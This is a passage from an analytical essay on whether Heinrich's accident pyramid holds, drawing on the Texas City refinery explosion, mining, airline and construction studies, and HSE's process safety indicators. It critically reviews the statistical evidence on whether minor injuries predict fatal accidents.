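- Cutting minor accidents by some percentage cuts severe accidents by the same percentage.

Hardly anyone disputes that minor accidents are more common than serious ones, but we can't infer their causes from how often they happen. Suppose a refinery has 300 harmless slips, 29 slips that cause bruises and one vessel that overflows and badly burns an operator. These accidents match Heinrich's ratio exactly, but preventing every slip would not make the vessel any less likely to overflow.

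Common causes don't guarantee a proportional reduction either. The number of severe accidents at a site is a sum over its hazards:

severe accidents = sum over hazards of (accidents from that hazard × share of them that turn out severe)

Take an invented warehouse with two hazards.

| Hazard | Accidents a year | Share severe | Severe accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
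| Forklift collisions | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |

If the warehouse halves its slips, its total accidents fall from 1,010 to 510 (about 50%) and its severe accidents fall from 2 to 1.5 (25%). If it halves its forklift collisions instead, severe accidents also fall by 25%, but total accidents fall by only 0.5%. The two programmes prevent the same number of severe accidents, but a manager who watches the total will think the first succeeded and the second wasted money. The total can mislead the manager even if the hazards share a cause. For example, bad lighting may contribute to both slips and collisions, but better lighting may prevent far more of one than of the other.

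The proportional claim holds within a single hazard if the share of accidents that are severe stays the same. If the warehouse halves its slips and one slip in a thousand is still severe, it also halves its severe slips. That share can change, for instance if the managers salt the car park but forget the roof, where a slip is much more likely to kill. Still, this is the sound part of Heinrich's reasoning, and it depends on comparing accidents of the same kind.

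### The critics' case

Fred Manuele, a safety consultant and former managing director at the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan, has been one of Heinrich's most persistent critics. He looked for the research behind the ratio but could not find it. Dan Petersen, who helped write the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, told Manuele that the new authors had relied entirely on the earlier editions.

Manuele suspects that the data never existed. At 300 harmless accidents in every 330, a study of 5,000 cases would need more than 4,500 files on events that hurt nobody, and companies rarely kept such files. His suspicion seems reasonable but is unproven, because Heinrich acknowledged that few records existed and could have collected new ones. Another safety writer, Paul Difford, replied to Manuele that no research shows Heinrich to have been wrong. This is a weak defence, because a ratio that nobody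 can check isn't evidence. According to Rebbitt, Difford himself rejects the proportional reduction and questions the common-cause claim.

Heinrich also kept changing the description of the 330 accidents, as Manuele found by comparing the editions:

| Edition | How Heinrich described the 330 accidents |
|---|---|
| 1931 | They "all have the same cause" |
| 1941 | They are "similar" and "of the same kind" |
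| 1950 and 1959 | They are of the same kind and involve the same person |

The numbers stayed the same throughout, and Heinrich did not explain the changes. The last version is hard to believe, because it requires one person to have 330 accidents of one kind. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. By Heinrich's ratio, this worker would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping uninjured.

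Manuele's other main argument is that severe accidents often have no minor forerunners. Manuele (2008), in *Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, drew on more than 1,200 accident investigation reports. Many serious injuries and deaths in them were one-off events with several interacting causes that did not appear in the data on frequent minor injuries. A large proportion happened during unusual work, when a process departed from normal operation, or near a source of high energy. At one company, 51% of the people killed over ten years were contractors. Texas City fits this description closely, since the unit was starting up and all the dead were contractors.

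However, these reports are poor evidence about causes. Manuele calls their average quality "abysmal" because most investigators stopped once they had found a worker's mistake. By 2011 Manuele had read more than 1,700 reports and judged the information on causes inadequate in about 80% of them. If investigators did so badly with serious accidents, companies probably recorded even less about the causes of minor ones. Some of the missing forerunners may have happened without anyone recording them.

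Manuele generally rejected the common-cause claim, but the 2008 article makes an exception for frequent accidents that involve a lot of energy, such as those with forklifts, cranes or electrical contacts, which may well indicate that someone could be killed. Petersen, despite having worked on Heinrich's book, similarly wrote in 1998 that accidents that temporarily disable people differ in type and cause from those that permanently disable or kill them.

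Manuele cites American insurance figures on injured workers' claims as evidence against the proportional claim. Between 1999 and 2003, the frequency of claims worth less than $2,000 fell by 34%, while the frequency of those worth more than $50,000 fell by only 7%. Claims of every size became rarer, so the figures are not evidence that preventing small injuries is useless or harmful. The comparison is rough, because the cost of a claim depends on medical prices as well as on the injury, and the figures combine all kinds of work. Researchers have since tested the proportional claim more directly by comparing minor injuries with deaths.

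Manuele also quotes a stronger statement from the consultancy DNV, that the rate of major accidents stays the same or rises slightly at companies that manage small accidents well. DNV wrote this in 2004 when it invited companies to fund research into the causes of major accidents. It did not get the funding, and Manuele gives no data from DNV to support the statement.

Rebbitt agrees that the famous ratios are unreliable but would still calculate ratios. A company can use its own records to establish its normal ratios and then look for changes. If one site suddenly reports far fewer near misses for each injury, its workers have probably stopped reporting them. This is a sensible use of the pyramid, and it doesn't require a universal ratio or common causes. But it does require enough severe events to calculate a ratio, and a refinery will not have enough explosions.

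### The defence: like with like

Busch thinks most of Heinrich's critics know the work only by hearsay. In the Safety Labs by Slice interview, Busch says Heinrich never presented 300-29-1 as a law of nature and used it as a memorable way to persuade senior managers, the book's main audience. Travelers has many of Heinrich's papers and some original notes in its archives, so more survives than Manuele had been able to find. Busch does not mention finding the cases behind the ratio in these documents.

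Busch (2019) concluded in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, a thesis based partly on this material, that some modern authors attribute claims to Heinrich that a proper reading of the texts does not support. The thesis concerns one school of safety writers who want to move the profession away from blaming workers, so it doesn't answer Manuele's objections point by point. Busch also accepts some criticism, for example that the 88% figure came from biased data, since people who file insurance claims have reasons to slant their accounts.

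*Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a blog review of the 1941 edition, explains most clearly that Heinrich compared each injury with similar accidents that did no harm. Fewer slips and falls are therefore little reason to expect fewer refinery explosions, and the reviewer cites the Baker Panel and the Texas City investigation as examples of that mistake. The reviewer also found signs that Heinrich did not take the numbers too seriously. Heinrich wrote that probably nobody would ever know the exact number of no-injury accidents, and elsewhere in the same edition gave a ratio of 1 to 82 to 2,553.

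On this reading, later users caused most of the harm by applying the ratio across different kinds of accidents. The reading has some support, since the explicit promise of a proportional reduction comes from Bird and Germain, and a company's total injury rate combines hazards that a careful reader of the 1941 edition would have kept separate.

But Heinrich's own wording encouraged some of this stretching of his claims. He added the word "similar" only in the second edition. In the first, he wrote that all 330 accidents have the same cause, which can be read in two ways. If he was defining a group of accidents by their common cause, the statement is true by definition and leaves open how many severe accidents belong to such a group. If he was reporting a finding about accidents in general, he needed evidence that nobody has seen. He also wrote more broadly that the main causes of no-injury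 accidents are "in average cases, identical" with the main causes of major injuries, which a manager could easily read as covering the whole plant.

It is also hard to decide when two causes are the same. In the research on unsafe acts, Heinrich assigned each accident either to a person's act or to a mechanical fault, never to both. If 88% of accidents fall into the single category "unsafe act", minor and severe accidents will nearly always appear to share a cause. A Pennsylvania study of 91,773 injuries in 1953, which Manuele cites for another purpose, allowed more than one cause per case and shows the same problem. Hazardous conditions played a part in 92% of the nonfatal injuries and 94% of the deaths, and unsafe acts in 93% and 97%. By these categories, fatal and nonfatal accidents had almost identical causes, but "hazardous conditions" is broad enough to cover both a wet floor and a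 jammed alarm. The common-cause claim is useful only when the cause is specific enough for somebody to fix.

### Texas City as a test

Measures that prevent slips, such as gritting paths and fitting handrails, would not have stopped the tower at Texas City from overflowing. They would not have opened the drain valve, corrected the level transmitter or connected the blowdown drum to a flare. The common-cause claim therefore fails for slips and the explosion when the causes are specific enough to repair.

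The claim that personal and process accidents share causes is more plausible at the level of the organisation, since tired staff can have both kinds. Yet Texas City had exhausted operators and a very low injury rate. Either the organisation's faults had little effect on injuries, or BP's safety campaigns and incomplete reporting masked that effect. In both cases, the injury rate would have been a poor way to detect those faults.

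Comparing the explosion with earlier events in the same unit gives a very different result. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted eight earlier serious releases from the unit's blowdown stack. Early in its investigation it had counted four since 1995, all of which formed ground-level clouds of flammable vapour that happened not to ignite, as reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*. In 1992, OSHA had cited a similar drum and stack elsewhere at the refinery as unsafe because they vented flammable material straight into the air.

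The Board also found that in over three-quarters of the unit's startups in the five years before the explosion, the tower level had risen above the transmitter's range, as it did on 23 March 2005.

These events are what Heinrich had in mind in 1941, accidents of the same kind as the disaster but with better luck. A vapour cloud that drifts away and one that reaches an idling truck may have the same cause. A flare would have dealt with both. An automatic shutdown triggered by a high liquid level would have stopped the tower from overfilling on any of these startups. So the common-cause claim looks right for this hazard, and BP had several chances to act on it.

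The high levels resemble the beginning of the accident and the releases its end. The drum served the whole unit, so some of the earlier releases may have started in equipment other than the tower. Lower levels in the tower would not have prevented those releases, but a flare would have burned off the vapour wherever it came from.

BP also could not have used the high levels to predict the date of the explosion. High levels occurred in most startups, and nearly all startups ended safely, so the operators came to regard them as normal. They were still worth preventing, because a tower that never fills above its normal level can't overflow.

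Manuele's point about missing forerunners therefore needs a small correction. The Texas City explosion had plenty of forerunners, but an injury database was the wrong place to look for them. They were precursors, meaning events or conditions that form part of a known path to a particular severe accident. Process safety specialists later built their own pyramid from leaks and other failures of this kind.

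The common-cause claim must therefore be judged hazard by hazard. At Texas City, it was false for slips and explosions but largely true for vapour releases and explosions. Andrew Hale of Delft University of Technology reached a similar position from the general evidence. Dunlop's *Beyond the safety triangle* reports that Hale considers it invalid to conclude from the pyramid that minor and major accidents have the same causes, and that he recommends working out the possible scenarios and concentrating on the incidents that could lead to major harm. It is hard to think of the right scenarios beforehand. BP's 2003 list of major risks omitted the blowdown drum, so even a manager who had read Heinrich carefully might not have known which of that year's 493 leaks could lead to major harm.

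## Whether small accidents predict large ones

Suppose the workers at a refinery put in 4 million hours a year and 20 of them have recordable injuries, a rate of 1.0 per 200,000 hours. The refinery has also gone ten years without an explosion. These two facts justify very different amounts of confidence, though a manager might present them together as a good safety record.

### What 20 injuries and no explosions can show

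Even if nothing changes at the refinery, it won't have exactly 20 injuries every year. If each hour of work carries the same tiny chance of an injury, and one injury doesn't make another more or less likely, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution:

chance of exactly k injuries = μ^k × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

Here μ is the average yearly count the refinery would have over a very long time under the same conditions. It can't be observed directly, so it has to be estimated from the count of 20. If μ were 12.2, a count of 20 or more would occur in only 2.5% of years, and if μ were 30.9, a count of 20 or fewer would occur in only 2.5% of years. These two values are the limits of the 95% interval. Since 4 million hours contain 20 blocks of 200,000, dividing the limits by 20 gives rates of about 0.6 and 1.5 injuries per 200,000 hours. One year of data thus gives a rough but usable estimate of the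 injury rate.

The explosion-free decade gives much less. If the chance of an explosion is p in every year, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)^10. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

If the annual chance of an explosion were 26%, one refinery in 20 would still get through a decade without one. A clean decade therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a refinery that explodes about every four years. Nobody would believe a real refinery was that dangerous, but only because of engineering knowledge and the history of other refineries. Ruling out an annual chance above 1 in 1,000 from a clean record alone would take about 3,000 years without an explosion. A hundred refineries could supply those years in three decades, but they would establish only the group's average risk, and one neglected refinery could be far above it.

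Suppose that poor maintenance raises the annual chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and that an explosion would injure 100 people. Slips, cuts and strains still cause an average of 20 injuries a year. Over thousands of years, occasional explosions would bring the average annual count to 21, up from 20.1 with good maintenance. But in 99 years out of 100 there is no explosion, so the count would keep varying around 20 until the year of an explosion, when it would jump to about 120.

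The lack of explosions is hardly more useful as a warning. The chance of a decade without an explosion is 99% at the lower risk and 90% at the higher one. After such a decade, someone who had thought the two risks equally likely would consider the lower one only slightly more likely, at 52% to 48%.

Airlines have the same difficulty. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang considered an airline that averages one fatal accident per decade. It has a 37% chance of a decade with none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more, so two equally safe airlines of this kind could easily have very different records. In 2017, accidents killed only eight of more than four billion passengers on scheduled flights worldwide. Barnett (2020) warned in *Aviation Safety* that 2017 alone would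 suggest deadly air accidents were about to disappear, although yearly death tolls vary a great deal.

A company can therefore measure its injury rate fairly well but its explosion risk hardly at all, so managers would like to use the first as a proxy for the second. They can't work out by arithmetic whether it is a good one. Good management might prevent both injuries and explosions, in which case a falling injury rate would be some evidence of a falling explosion risk. Researchers have looked for this link in several industries, mostly by comparing injuries with deaths, because deaths, unlike explosions, are common enough to analyse.

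### Deaths in American mines

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018), from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, is the most detailed of these tests. It examines whether a mine's accidents in one year predict a death there in the next, using the accident reports that every mine must file with its federal regulator.

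The data cover 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. Nearly half were sand and gravel mines, and a fifth were coal mines. At least one person died in 668 mine-years, a mine-year being one mine in one year. Judging by how long the mines operated, that is about three mine-years in every thousand. (The article also gives the share of mine-years without a death as 86.3%, which can't be right if only 668 had one.)

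Yorio and Moore sorted the lesser events into four types. Three are injuries: those that disabled someone permanently, those that kept someone from work or normal duties for days, and those that needed only medical treatment beyond first aid. The fourth covers events that hurt nobody but that mines must still report, such as unplanned roof falls, gas ignitions, floods, hoist failures and fires that burn for more than half an hour. This group is much more alarming than Heinrich's 300 harmless accidents because it leaves out events such as slips that hurt nobody, which mines don't have to report.

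They used logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to one or more counts:

log(odds of a death this year) = a + b × (events of one type last year)

The odds are the chance of a death divided by the chance of no death. Each additional event multiplies those odds by the odds ratio, e^b, so a ratio of 1 means the event has no predictive value. Yorio and Moore first tested each type of event on its own, then put all four types into one model with the hours worked at the mine.

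| Events in the previous year | Number | Odds ratio, taken singly (95% interval) | Odds ratio, with hours and other types controlled for (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injuries | 1,613 | 6.63 (4.84–9.09) | 1.37 (1.05–1.82) |
| Injuries with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) | 1.01 (0.99–1.02) |
| Injuries with medical treatment only | 47,643 | 1.19 (1.12–1.26) | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) |
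| Reportable events without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 (1.04–1.12) | 1.02 (1.01–1.03) |

Each type of incident predicted deaths on its own, but much of this was because some mines were larger than others. If two mines are equally careful but one has ten times as many workers, it will have about ten times as many injuries and ten times the chance of a death. Injuries will then seem to predict deaths, even though an hour's work is equally dangerous at both mines. In the combined model, doubling the hours worked raised the odds of a death by about 70%, and the odds ratio for disabling injuries fell from 6.63 to 1.37.

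Ordinary injuries lost all or nearly all of their predictive value. The two ordinary types made up 99% of the nonfatal injuries in the data, and a recordable injury rate counts mostly these types. Their odds ratios may still be slightly above 1. At a large mine with 50 extra lost-time injuries, a ratio of 1.01 per injury would raise the odds of a death by about 60%, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

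Defenders of the pyramid can point to a simpler comparison in the same article. Mines that had a death the next year averaged 3.6 lost-time injuries per 200,000 hours worked, while the others averaged 1.7. The relative difference was much larger for reportable events without injury, which averaged 1.2 at mines with a death the next year and 0.2 at the others. In the combined model, these events still predicted deaths, but ordinary injuries did not.

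About three-quarters of these events were falls of the roof or rock face. Yorio and Moore suggest that the events predicted deaths because they could easily have killed someone. That is plausible, and it would make them precursors like BP's vapour releases. But roof falls happen in underground mines, and the model did not control for the type of mine. The count may have predicted deaths partly because it distinguished underground mines from gravel pits, and underground mines are dangerous for many other reasons.

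The results don't support a fixed ratio, because the estimate depends too much on the choice of model. Yorio and Moore calculated that, when each type of event was modeled separately, about 83 events without injury had the same effect as one disabling injury. But they added odds ratios, which should be multiplied. The odds ratio is 1.08 for an event without injury and 6.63 for a disabling injury, and 1.08^25 is about 6.8, so the correct figure is about 25. In the combined model, it is about 16.

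Yorio and Moore also measured severity by the days of work lost to injuries. After controlling for hours, they found odds ratios of 0.95 for mines that had lost 1 to 16 days, 1.75 for 17 to 100 days and 2.69 for more than 100, compared with mines that had lost none. This looks more like Heinrich's triangle, because the effect grows steadily with severity. However, they chose these groups after trying several and seeing where the effects changed, which tends to produce a regular pattern.

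The study therefore gives both sides some support. There were warning signs before fatal years, and a regulator choosing mines to inspect would do well to look at disabling injuries and roof falls. A regulator who used the total number of injuries would mostly pick out large mines. The evidence on prevention is weaker than the researchers claim. They conclude that mines which reduce their lesser incidents can expect fewer deaths, by an unknown amount, but they only observed which mines had deaths and did not test whether preventing lesser incidents reduced them. They also did not compare the causes of lesser incidents with the causes of deaths. In ISHN's *The “safety triangle”* (2018), Yorio named the common causes of lesser injuries and deaths as an important subject for future research.

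It would also be a mistake to apply these results to refinery explosions. Yorio and Moore recorded only whether a mine had any deaths in a year, partly so that one catastrophe would not distort the results. A year like 2010 at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, when an explosion killed 29 miners, therefore counts the same as a year in which a truck killed one miner. Very few mines had more than one death in a year, so almost all the fatal accidents in the study killed one person.

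Such accidents often come from hazards that also cause many lesser events. A rock that falls from the roof may kill a miner, break an arm or land on an empty floor, depending on where people are standing. But the barrier failures before the Texas City explosion had injured nobody. The mining data also included 668 fatal mine-years, and there are far fewer refinery disasters to analyse.

### Airlines and construction companies

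Air crashes are closer to refinery explosions, because they are rare and can kill everyone on board. Barnett and Wang measured the danger of each airline by the chance that a passenger would die on a randomly chosen flight:

death risk per flight = sum of the fractions of passengers killed in each accident ÷ number of flights

Each crash adds to the sum the fraction of its passengers who died, so a crash that kills everyone adds 1 and one that kills a fifth adds 0.2. For the large established American airlines between 1987 and 1996, the sum was 6.63 over 44.7 million flights, so a passenger's risk of death was about 1 in 6.5 million per flight.

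Barnett and Wang then compared passengers' risk of death with nonfatal incidents and accidents per 100,000 departures at the major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. The correlations were all negative, ranging from −0.10 for incidents to −0.34 for serious accidents, so airlines with more nonfatal events tended to have slightly safer records for passengers. They also noted that reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at these airlines between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level. They concluded that nonfatal events are valuable for learning how to prevent accidents but don't help measure how safe an airline currently is.

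This evidence is weaker than it looks. The established airlines had only 15 fatal accidents in the decade from 1987, and by the study's own calculations, the differences between them were no greater than chance could produce. USAir's risk was about five times that of the others in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If the airlines were equally safe, their death records differed only by luck, and no measure could have predicted the differences. Airlines that report more incidents may also fix more problems, but there were too few crashes to test this. The change over time is also hard to interpret, because airlines may have become more willing to report incidents.

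Injury counts can also be too noisy. In one example from *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) compare the recordable injury rates (TRIR) of a company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours and another with 24 in 6 million. The rates are 1.4 and 0.8, but their 95% intervals overlap (0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19), so the smaller company could well be the safer one. A company needs about 300 million hours of work to establish that its rate is 1.0 and not 0.9 or 1.1. BP's 1,800 employees at Texas City would have taken more than 80 years to work that many.

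The researchers also analysed 15 years of monthly figures from ten construction companies. They fitted a model to each company's past injury rates and tested how well it predicted later ones. They reported that the rate was 96% to 98% random and predicted later rates reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. They found no association between a company's recordable injury rate and its deaths, and inferred that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons.

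That inference goes too far. If a monthly injury rate is almost entirely noise, it will have little association with anything, even if injuries and deaths have identical causes. The article gives neither the number of deaths nor the size of the estimated association, so readers can't tell whether a moderate link would have been detectable. Its total of 3.26 trillion hours worked must also be wrong, because ten construction companies would have needed more than 100 million full-time workers every year to reach it. Perhaps someone wrote trillion instead of billion. An earlier version of the paper (Hallowell and colleagues, 2020) gives the period as 17 years in one place and 15 in another.

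The arithmetic about precision doesn't depend on these data and holds up well. It may matter more to a manager than the reason for the missing association, because next month's injury rate won't help predict a death whether injuries and deaths have separate causes or the rate is too noisy to reveal shared ones.

Some of the same researchers have since found a more favourable result for injury rates. In *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) studied 31 utility and construction organisations. Over three months in 2024, trained observers at each organisation watched crews and recorded how many high-energy hazards had a direct control. A high-energy hazard carries more than 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of an adult falling two metres. A direct control is a safeguard that still works if someone makes a mistake, such as a harness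 that stops a fall. The researchers also had injury records for the 18 months before the observations and the four months after.

Companies with lower past injury rates tended to have better control of high-energy hazards later, and companies with better control tended to have fewer serious injuries and deaths. This suggests that the injury rate carries some information about management, at least across companies over a year and a half. The study is small, however. The researchers excluded five companies whose observers disagreed too much and three more as outliers, which left a sample close to or below the 26 companies they had calculated they needed. They also measured control of hazards such as falls and moving vehicles, and a company could control these very well and still neglect a relief system.

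### Injuries that could have killed

Another line of research sorts injuries by how serious they could have been. A broken foot counts as one recordable injury whether the worker stepped on a stone in the car park or caught the foot under a forklift, but the forklift accident could easily have killed the worker.

*New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (Krause, 2010) reports on a study by the safety consultancy BST for seven global companies, including ExxonMobil, Shell and the mining company BHP Billiton. The companies were worried because their recordable injury rates were falling but their serious injuries and deaths were not. The consultants found that about 80% of lesser injuries had little potential to be serious, and that serious injuries often had different causes from lesser ones.

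Krause cited Texas City, Upper Big Branch and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig as disasters that followed years of low or improving injury rates. But Krause picked these cases because the disasters had happened. To show that a low injury rate is no reassurance, one would also need to count the many companies that had low rates and no disaster. Krause's firm also advised companies on preventing serious injuries, so it had a commercial interest in the finding.

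*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, by Donald Martin and Alison Black (2015), gives a fuller account of this research. The team collected 1,028 written descriptions of serious injuries, lesser injuries and near misses from 2008 and 2009. Reviewers judged whether each event could reasonably have killed or seriously injured someone if it happened again, and they agreed more than 90% of the time. Across the companies, an average of 21% of reported cases had this potential, with a range of 10% to 36%.

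This range affects comparisons of injury rates. At the extremes Martin and Black found, if two companies each reported 100 injuries, one would have 10 that could have been fatal and the other 36.

Martin and Black then compared causes in a random sample of 90 cases, of which 55 were serious or could have been.

| Main cause | Serious or potentially serious (55 cases) | No serious potential (35 cases) |
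|---|---|---|
| Breakdown in a life-saving rule or programme | 42% | 0% |
| Unrecognised change during a routine task | 29% | 17% |
| Other human factors | 11% | 74% |

The difference is very large, but some of it comes from the way the team set up the comparison. Companies write life-saving rules for work at height, confined spaces and other deadly situations. Someone who strains their back lifting a box usually has no such rule to break, so the 0% is close to being true by definition. The reviewers also judged an event's potential partly from its circumstances, which helps explain why the circumstances of the two groups differed. In a second analysis, a decision tree classified 78% of 457 cases correctly, but labelling every case serious would have been right 70% of the time, because 319 of the cases belonged to the serious group.

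Bayona and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem in *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People*. They had a panel of construction safety experts propose seven factors that might distinguish severe accidents, then looked for these factors in real cases without knowing how badly anyone had been hurt. Two factors, missing direct controls and a work plan that was missing or that workers had not followed, were more common in serious cases. None of the human factors made a significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with the 74% and 11% in Martin and Black's table, though the studies may have defined human factors differently.

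Even this comparison was not entirely neutral. The researchers defined low-severity injuries as those involving less than 500 joules and potentially serious cases as those with more than 1,500 joules and no direct control, so missing controls were bound to be common in the second group. The more interesting result is that actual serious injuries and deaths did not differ from the potentially serious cases on any of the seven factors. If that holds, companies can learn about fatal accidents from the much larger number of events that could have been fatal.

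This research gives good reason to separate incidents like the forklift from incidents like the stone in the car park. It provides little evidence about explosions, because Martin and Black deliberately excluded fires, explosions and process accidents with several deaths. They were interested in accidents that kill one person and thought that disasters might bias the results. Krause used Texas City to introduce the problem, but the published analysis included no accident like it.

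### Why the results conflict

Some of these studies seem to contradict one another, as do some older ones. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found evidence that fatal and lesser accidents have distinct causes, according to Yorio and Moore, but Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) found consistent causes across severities on British railways. Differences in what each study compared help explain most of the disagreement.

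| Study | Hazards | Allowance for exposure | Severe outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorio and Moore, types taken singly | Mixed | None | A year with any death | Every type of event predicts deaths |
| Yorio and Moore, combined model | Mixed | Hours worked | A year with any death | Only disabling injuries and reportable events without injury do |
| Hallowell and colleagues | Mixed | Hours worked | Deaths | No association |
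| Barnett and Wang | Mixed | Departures or flights | Passenger deaths, including whole-plane losses | Weak negative correlation |
| Martin and Black | Mixed | Not applicable | Serious injuries and single deaths | Different causes |
| Bellamy (2015) | Separated by type | Not applicable | Deaths | Same causes in different proportions |

Combining accidents from different hazards makes minor and severe accidents look unrelated. In Australia, vehicles were involved in 42% of work deaths in 2024, according to Safe Work Australia, while more than a third of serious compensation claims came from body stressing, such as muscle strains from lifting. Comparing all deaths with all claims will show different causes, because it largely means comparing vehicle accidents with lifting injuries. This doesn't show that fatal and nonfatal crashes have different causes.

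Bellamy (2015) made the narrower comparison with Dutch accident data. As Bayona and colleagues describe the study, it examined 36 kinds of barrier failure and found that every identified cause of a fatal accident also appeared in nonfatal accidents with the same type of hazard, though in different proportions. Among explosion accidents, for example, ventilation had failed in 36% of the fatal cases and 13% of the nonfatal ones. A safety engineer could have found the ventilation problem in the nonfatal accidents, but might have given it too low a priority by ranking causes by frequency.

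Car crashes in New Zealand show a similar pattern. AA (2017), a report from the country's motoring association, compared 200 crashes that caused serious injuries with 100 that caused deaths. It used the "Safe System" approach, which looks for failures in four areas, including the behaviour of road users. Failures in each area played a significant part in both groups, but fatal crashes were more likely to involve failures in all four at once. So severe accidents may differ from lesser ones in how many things go wrong together, even when the same kinds of failure occur in both.

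Exposure has the opposite effect and makes unrelated accidents look connected. People work more hours at a large mine, so it has more accidents of every kind. Any study that compares raw counts across sites will therefore find that small accidents predict large ones, which explains much of the gap between the two sets of odds ratios from mining. Dividing by hours removes the effect of size, but not the effect of more dangerous work. An hour in a gravel pit counts the same as an hour underground, so a difference in injury rates may still reflect the kind of mine more than how well it is run.

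Researchers can test whether small accidents predict large ones only if the large ones happen often enough to analyse. Single deaths in mining do, given 13 years of data from thousands of mines. The most useful study of disasters is probably the one of airlines, but it had too few fatal crashes to distinguish safe airlines from lucky ones. None of these studies tests whether a refinery's injury rate predicts an explosion.

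A low injury rate could still be some evidence that an explosion is less likely. Suppose, as a generous assumption, that half of all refineries are well run, with an average injury rate of 0.8 and a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an explosion, and that the other half are badly run, with an average injury rate of 1.2 and a 1 in 100 chance. A randomly chosen refinery then has about a 1 in 180 chance of an explosion each year. If it has 16 injuries in 4 million hours, a rate of 0.8, the chance that it is well run rises from 50% to 82%, and its estimated chance of an explosion falls to about 1 in 380.

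The calculation assumes that badly run refineries have 50% more injuries than well-run ones. If that were true, BP's executives would have been right to take some comfort from their injury figures. But the mining results suggest that the link between ordinary injuries and even single deaths is much weaker than that, and Texas City had badly neglected equipment despite its very low injury rate. If badly run refineries have the same injury rate as well-run ones, perhaps because they run just as many campaigns about handrails and seat belts, the estimate stays at 1 in 180 after counting the 16 injuries.

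## Indicators designed for major accidents

In 2004, an executive could not have worked out from the injury rate whether the Texas City refinery was likely to explode, and a decade without an explosion would have been little help. The remaining option is to measure the barriers against an explosion. A technician can test an alarm even when nothing has gone wrong, and a company can count how often one barrier failed and another prevented an accident. British and American bodies published methods for doing this in the years after the explosion. The nuclear industry already had a more mathematical method.

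### From a disaster to an indicator

The British method comes from *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide usually called HSG254. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that investigated BP's Grangemouth complex, wrote it with the Chemical Industries Association. A company following the guide describes the accidents that could happen at its site, lists the controls that should prevent each one, and decides what each control has to achieve before choosing what to measure. BP instead started with the injury figures it already had and judged its safety by them.

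For the tower at Texas City, the accident to prevent is that liquid rises to the top, spills into an open drum and forms a vapour cloud near people. The method might then produce measures like these:

| Barrier | Its condition | Its failures |
|---|---|---|
| Level transmitter | Share of transmitters that read correctly when checked | Startups in which the reading was badly wrong |
| High-level alarm | Share of alarms that sound at the right level when tested | Times an alarm stayed silent above that level |
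| Startup procedure | Share of startups with a completed safety review | Startups in which the level rose too high |
| Drum or flare | Share of relief equipment that meets current design standards | Releases of liquid or vapour from the stack |
| Distance from people | Share of trailers with a proper risk analysis | Trailers found too close to a running unit |

Almost every row would have shown trouble before March 2005. The fourth has a gap, because tests can't reveal missing barriers, and the most important thing about the tower was that it had no automatic shutdown and no flare. HSE's guide partly addresses this by suggesting that companies count how much of their safety-critical equipment meets current standards, which would have identified a 1950s-style blowdown drum as a problem.

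Some arithmetic shows why one barrier can matter so much. If the barriers fail independently of one another,

overflows a year = startups a year × chance the level rises too high × chance the alarm fails × chance the operators miss it anyway

Suppose the tower starts up twice a year, the level rises too high in three startups out of four, and the alarm and the operators each fail one time in 20. The expected rate is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00375 overflows a year, or one in about 270 years. If the alarm jams, its chance of failing rises to 1 and the expected rate rises twentyfold, to about one overflow in 13 years, although nobody has been hurt.

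The real figure would probably be worse, because barriers at a neglected plant don't fail independently. Poor maintenance at Texas City disabled the sight glass, the alarm and the transmitter together. HSE uses the psychologist James Reason's model, in which an accident happens when holes in successive layers of defence line up. If one inadequate maintenance budget makes holes in several layers, they will line up much more often than the multiplication implies.

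Designing these indicators depends on someone having thought of the accident beforehand, and BP's list of major risks had left out the unit that exploded. To identify possible accidents, HSE recommends reviewing past incidents, near misses and audits, and asking the workforce.

### Two indicators for each barrier

HSE's main proposal is to pair the indicators, so that every important control has one lagging indicator and one or two leading ones. For instruments and alarms, the guide selects these:

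- Lagging: the number of safety-critical instruments and alarms that fail to work as designed, in use or during testing.
- Leading: the percentage of tests completed on schedule, and the percentage of repairs completed on schedule.

A lagging indicator of this kind is very different from an injury rate, since the failure need not hurt anyone or even cause a leak. Managers also learn something when the pair disagree. If technicians complete every test but alarms keep failing, the testing programme isn't working. If tests are late but alarms rarely fail, HSE suggests that the company is probably measuring something too far removed from what keeps the alarms working. (It could also be luck, or too few tests to find the failures.)

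The weakness of these indicators is that they depend on honest records, and the supervisor at Texas City falsely initialed the alarm checklist. If a unit has 40 alarms, four of them faulty, and technicians test them all, the unit reports 100% completion and four failures. If they test only ten but sign for all 40, it still reports 100% completion but, on average, only one failure. Skipping tests therefore makes the lagging indicator look better without changing the leading one.

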